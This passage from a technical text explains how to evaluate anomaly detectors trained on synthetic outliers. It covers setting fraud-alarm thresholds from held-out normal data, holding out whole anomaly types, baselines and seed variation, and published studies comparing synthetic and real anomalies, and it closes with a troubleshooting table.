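The card data contain about 142,000 ordinary payments and 246 frauds a day. Suppose the bank's investigators can check about 300 false alarms a day, or roughly 0.2% of ordinary payments. The bank scores 50,000 held-out ordinary payments and sets the threshold at the 100th highest score. On new payments of the same kind, it can expect about 284 false alarms a day.

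Suppose the detector also catches 60% of frauds at this threshold, or 148 a day. Investigators then get 432 alarms a day, of which 34% are correct. If fraud were ten times rarer, the same detector would raise 299 alarms a day, of which only 5% would be correct.

The false alarm rate is an estimate. With 50,000 held-out payments, the true average is likely between 230 and 340 false alarms a day (a 95% range). With only 5,000, the threshold would be the tenth highest score, and the range would widen to between 140 and 490. Both ranges assume future payments resemble the held-out ones.

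Each version of the detector needs its own threshold, so the bank can compare the share of frauds each one catches at the same false alarm rate.

### Holding out whole types of anomaly

A random split of the labelled frauds puts every scheme in both training and test data, so it measures only how well the detector recognises schemes it was trained on. To imitate a new scheme, the bank has to remove all examples of one scheme from training, test on that scheme alone, and repeat for each of the others. If the bank also uses frauds to choose the noise scale or the network, those frauds must come from schemes other than the one being tested.

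The average score should exclude anomaly types the detector saw in training. For example, excluding the digits A³ had trained on lowered its AUC on a mixture of digits from 0.88 to about 0.77. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* lists unseen types separately and gives the spread between runs. On photographs from MVTec AD, one detector's spread was below 0.01 for most products but 0.044 for one of them.

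If the detector catches 30 of 50 frauds from a held-out scheme, its true detection rate for that scheme could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%. With a test set this small, the bank can detect only a large difference between two detectors.

A bank without any labelled frauds has to learn how well its detector works by using it, and checking the alarms won't show which frauds it misses. In the example, about one in 1,440 payments without an alarm is a fraud, so finding ten missed frauds by random checks would mean checking about 14,400 payments. Customers' complaints are an easier way to find missed frauds.

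### Baselines and repeated runs

A classifier trained on noise should at least beat a range check, isolation forest and the distance to the nearest normal examples. Emmott and colleagues built 4,369 test sets from 19 public data sets and ran six detectors on them. Isolation forest ranked among the top three on 17 of the 19 data sets, compared with five for the one-class support vector machine. Isolation forest also needs almost no tuning, so it is a fair minimum standard.

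It is also essential to compare the detector with a version trained without synthetic outliers. If there are known anomalies, this is the same classifier trained on the same features and labels. If there are none, the classifier would have no examples of anomalies to learn from, so the nearest equivalent is a simple score from the same features or network. For A³, that was the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which usually beat the alarm network trained only on noise.

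Each comparison needs several random seeds, because the seed changes both the noise and the network's starting weights. Suppose adding noise changes the AUC by +0.03, +0.01, −0.02, +0.04 and −0.01 in five pairs of runs. The mean gain is 0.01 with a standard error of about 0.011, so the noise may have had no effect. Repeating the runs doesn't make up for a small set of test anomalies, since every run uses the same ones.

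Chance variation between runs also makes published rankings hard to interpret when detectors score almost the same. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading detectors on older industrial benchmarks often differ by less than one percentage point in how well they outline defects. The paper introduces a harder replacement, with more than 8,000 images of eight products. The best detectors average below 60% on it by the same measure, which leaves more room for real differences.

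### What a score on synthetic outliers can rule out

A high score on fresh synthetic outliers shows that the detector has learned its training task, but is no evidence that it will catch real anomalies. For example, if the synthetic outliers are pixel noise, a detector can score almost perfectly while accepting every image that isn't noise.

A low score on new points from the classifier's own noise distribution is more informative than a high one. It means that training failed, someone swapped the labels, or the noise is too similar to the normal data.

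Synthetic outliers that differ from the training noise can expose particular weaknesses. If a detector trained on wide Gaussian noise accepts most payments with shuffled features, it has probably learned little about how the features relate. A payment recorded in cents instead of dollars is also a useful test, because the bank knows the amount is wrong. Passing these tests doesn't show that the detector catches other kinds of anomalies.

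### Training on synthetic outliers, testing on real ones

Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*, tested how well a detector trained on synthetic outliers catches real ones, using 19 public data sets. They trained a random forest on 70% of each data set, with either the real outliers or synthetic ones in their place, and tested it on the remaining 30%, which was always real. They then measured how much performance dropped when the training outliers were synthetic.

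Their measure was Cohen's kappa, the agreement between predicted and true labels beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

A perfect classifier scores 1. One that never flags anything scores 0, however high its accuracy.

They generated three kinds of outlier from the normal data:

- Global outliers were uniform over a box slightly larger than the normal range.
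- Local outliers came from a mixture of Gaussians that they fitted to the normal data and then widened, multiplying the variances by five.
- Dependency outliers had realistic values in each feature but no relation between features, much like shuffled data.

All three caused a rather large drop in kappa, which the study plots without giving values. Uniform outliers caused the smallest drop, but not because they resembled the real ones. In a separate comparison, Steinbuss and Böhm fitted distributions to the real outliers and trained on samples from those distributions. A mixture of Gaussians and a vine copula, which models the dependence between features, caused only a small drop, but a uniform distribution fitted poorly.

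Steinbuss and Böhm hypothesize that training against uniform outliers produces a well-calibrated one-class classifier, as in the theorem of Steinwart and colleagues, which doesn't require the outliers to resemble real anomalies. Their hypothesis fits the theory well, but the threshold may also have contributed, since kappa, like the MCC, depends on it.

The result is hard to reconcile with their survey of eleven sampling rules, in which outliers made by shuffling features did better than outliers drawn uniformly from a box. The survey used other classifiers and included artificial test outliers, and either difference could explain the reversal. The new study also left out data sets with 53 and 166 features to save time, so it doesn't show that uniform outliers work in high dimensions.

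The same study used synthetic outliers as test data for detectors that train without them. Every detector had a higher average area under the precision–recall curve on uniform outliers than on real ones. The detectors ranked similarly on both, with isolation forest and a nearest-neighbour method doing well. But the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares a point's density with that of its neighbours, was worst on uniform outliers and best on local and dependency outliers when it used only five neighbours. Isolation forest was close to chance on dependency outliers. A bank that chose its detector on synthetic outliers could therefore rank the same detector best or worst, depending on which kind of outlier it generated.

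### Choosing a detector with synthetic outliers

Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?*, tested this use of synthetic outliers on recordings of industrial machines. Each of their 208 candidate detectors paired one of four pretrained audio networks with one of 52 ways of summarising a recording over time, and scored a recording by its distance to the nearest normal one. For each of 174 tasks, the researchers chose a detector using only normal recordings and synthetic outliers, then checked its AUC on real faults.

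The table shows regret, which is how many percentage points lower the chosen detector's AUC is than the best candidate's. The results average two versions of the distance score.

| Synthetic outliers | Chosen by AUC | Chosen by AUC bound |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 7.89 | 5.36 |
| Gaussian fitted to the features | 6.29 | 5.67 |
| Shuffled features | 5.54 | 4.97 |
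| Shuffled features and real recordings of other machines or conditions | 4.28 | 4.33 |

Choosing at random gave a regret of 7.93, so AUC on standard Gaussian noise was practically worthless. The noise was so easy to detect that 96.5% to 100% of the AUCs were exactly 1, depending on the version of the score and the set of machines. AUC therefore gave almost no basis for choosing.

The AUC bound is a lower limit on AUC that depends only on the means and variances of the scores. If the mean score of the outliers exceeds that of normal data by $\mu$, then

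$$\text{AUC} \ge \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma_{\text{normal}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{outlier}}^2}.$$

Suppose both groups of scores follow Gaussians with standard deviation 1. When their means are 4 apart, the AUC is 0.998 and the bound is 0.89. When their means are 8 apart, the AUC is indistinguishable from 1, but the bound rises to 0.97. The bound can therefore still rank detectors whose AUCs are all nearly 1.

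The Gaussian noise probably contributed little to the drop in regret from 7.89 to 5.36. Choosing the detector whose scores varied least on normal recordings, without using any outliers, gave a regret of 5.53, so most of the useful information probably came from the normal recordings.

Shuffled features did better. With a distance score corrected for local density, choosing by the bound gave a regret of 3.67 on the machines reserved for evaluation, compared with 4.76 for choosing with labelled faults from other machines. Wilkinghoff and Tan recommend shuffled features as the default when nothing is known about machine types or operating conditions. Synthetic outliers can therefore help to choose among distance-based detectors, but the resulting AUC doesn't measure how many real faults the chosen detector will catch.

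### Choosing a threshold with synthetic defects

Even a good ranking is of little use with a badly placed threshold. Das, Gangireddy and colleagues (2026), in *FLASH*, tested whether synthetic defects can set one. Their method asks an image generator for a few pictures of a damaged product, cuts out the defects and pastes them into many normal pictures. They used these pictures and held-out normal ones to find the threshold with the highest F1, which combines precision and recall:

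$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

They then applied the threshold to real defects from MVTec AD 2. For reference, they also set thresholds using the real test defects, which nobody could do in practice. The table gives the mean F1 for eight products, both for flagging whole images and for marking the defective pixels.

| Detector | Images, real defects | Images, FLASH | Pixels, real defects | Pixels, FLASH |
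|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaDiM | 80.4% | 79.1% | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| PatchCore | 82.5% | 74.6% | 26.1% | 18.1% |
| AnomalyDINO | 81.5% | 77.1% | 33.6% | 26.1% |
| Dinomaly | 81.8% | 77.5% | 31.9% | 22.5% |
| SuperADD | 83.6% | 78.1% | 51.5% | 38.4% |

The synthetic thresholds kept 91% to 98% of the reference performance on images, but only 51% to 78% on pixels. Das and colleagues conclude that synthetic defects are a workable substitute for real ones for setting thresholds.

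The image results are much weaker evidence than they look. On sheet metal, all five detectors had an F1 score of exactly 88.24%, both with FLASH and with simpler synthetic defects made from Perlin noise. Identical scores from such different detectors suggest that the thresholds flagged every image. Flagging every image gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of defective images, $p$, so F1 is $2p/(1+p)$, which is 88.24% when 90 of 114 images are defective.

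PaDiM's scores with FLASH fit this pattern on seven of the eight products. Flagging every image would score about 79% on average across all eight, as high as FLASH's best result in the table. Such a threshold would be useless in a factory where one part in a hundred is defective. Maximising F1 on a mixture with many defects encourages low thresholds. Using normal data to set the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate avoids this problem.

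The pixel results are more informative, because a detector that flags every pixel would score badly when defects are small. By pixel F1, the synthetic thresholds worked well for some products and badly for others. SuperADD scored 52% on rice, compared with 59% for the reference, but 17% on wall plugs, compared with 54%. In a separate test on three products, making the defects from 14 generated pictures instead of three raised Dinomaly's pixel F1 from 33% to 44%, but SuperADD's only from 58% to 59%.

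### Tuning the outliers to the test set

A researcher who tries several kinds of synthetic outlier and reports the one with the best test score has used the test anomalies to design the detector. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, measured how much this matters across 420 image tasks. They made outliers by altering normal pictures in 13 ways, such as erasing a patch, rotating the picture or adding noise. In some tasks, the test anomalies were also altered normal pictures, so the researchers knew exactly how well the training outliers matched them.

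The next table shows Deep SAD's AUC on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the anomalies are photographs of other kinds of object.

| Training outliers | Erased patch | Flipped | Inverted colours | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased patch | 0.999 | 0.580 | 0.556 | 0.592 |
| Flipped | 0.727 | 0.876 | 0.731 | 0.691 |
| Inverted colours | 0.674 | 0.659 | 0.973 | 0.695 |

Picking the best training outliers for each of the three artificial anomalies gives a mean AUC of 0.95. Choosing without knowing the anomalies would give 0.75 on average. On other objects, where none of the training outliers match the anomalies, every choice gives 0.70 or less.

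Training with outliers that poorly match the real anomalies can be worse than training with none. When the test anomalies had an erased patch, nine of the 13 alterations, including added noise, made an autoencoder significantly worse than ordinary training did. Only the three that changed a small part of the picture improved it. The erased patches in the test averaged 19% of the picture's width. Training with patches up to 40% of the width helped, while patches of 60% or more did harm.

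A detector can also do better on average while doing worse on some types of anomaly, as happened when Ye and colleagues labelled shirts. With aeroplanes as normal data and rotated aeroplanes as outliers, Deep SAD did better on average than Deep SVDD, which uses no outliers, but worse on cars and trucks, the anomalies Deep SVDD had detected best.

Yoo and colleagues criticise published work for choosing different outliers for different test sets. Their examples include outlier exposure, where researchers used Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-22K for ImageNet. That example is less clearly a fault, because a user can reasonably choose auxiliary pictures in the same format as the normal ones without knowing the anomalies. Choosing a noise scale by its score on the test defects is harder to defend, since a factory without labelled defects couldn't do it.

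Unlabelled data offer a partial solution if they contain some anomalies. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) adjusts the alteration that creates synthetic outliers until these outliers and the normal images together resemble an unlabelled validation set. Across 41 tasks, this beat methods with settings chosen by hand without labels. *TSA on AutoPilot* (Deforce, Lee and colleagues) addresses the same problem in time series, where results are also sensitive to the type of outlier. Neither approach can tune for an anomaly that the unlabelled data don't contain.

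Researchers with labelled anomalies should choose settings on some types of anomaly and report results on others. Benchmark designers can help enforce this separation. Heckler-Kram and colleagues, for example, keep the true defect outlines for their test set on a server that scores submissions, which makes tuning on them harder. Researchers should also report how many settings they tried and give the typical result as well as the best.

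### From symptoms to causes

A failed test often indicates why the detector failed. In the table, the detector's threshold was set using held-out normal data unless otherwise noted. Several of the remedies change the synthetic outliers, but adding a few real anomalies may help more. *ISP-AD* (2026), a data set of industrial images with synthetic and real defects, supports starting with synthetic defects and then adding a small number of real ones to refine the boundary.

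| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss near zero, AUC near 0.5 on real anomalies | The noise is too far away, like pixel noise at twice the distance of any image | Try shuffled features or noise in a feature space, after checking that real anomalies have different features from normal data |
| Training loss stuck near 0.69 with equal numbers of normal points and outliers | The outliers have almost the same distribution as the normal data, or training failed | Widen the noise; if the loss doesn't fall, check the labels and learning rate |
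| Many false alarms at the default threshold of 0.5 | The outliers overlap the normal data, as when narrow noise made the ideal classifier reject 29% of it | Set the threshold on held-out normal data, then reduce the weight of the noise if the ranking is also poor |
| Many false alarms after setting the threshold | Normal data have changed, or the held-out set was too small | Reset the threshold on more and newer data, and look for a new camera, sensor or customer group |
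| Large spread between seeds | Many boundaries separate the noise equally well, or training is unstable | Use outliers closer to the normal data and stronger regularisation, or average the scores of several networks |
| Known types caught, unseen types missed | The labelled anomalies lie on one side of the normal data, like the unusually large frauds | Give the noise more weight and add labels from a different type |
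| AUC well below 0.5 | The score is reversed, or extreme points count as normal, as they can with shuffled features | Check the sign of the score, then add uniform outliers and a range check |
| Good AUC, but few alarms are correct | Anomalies are rare | Compare detectors at the false alarm rate that the investigators can handle |
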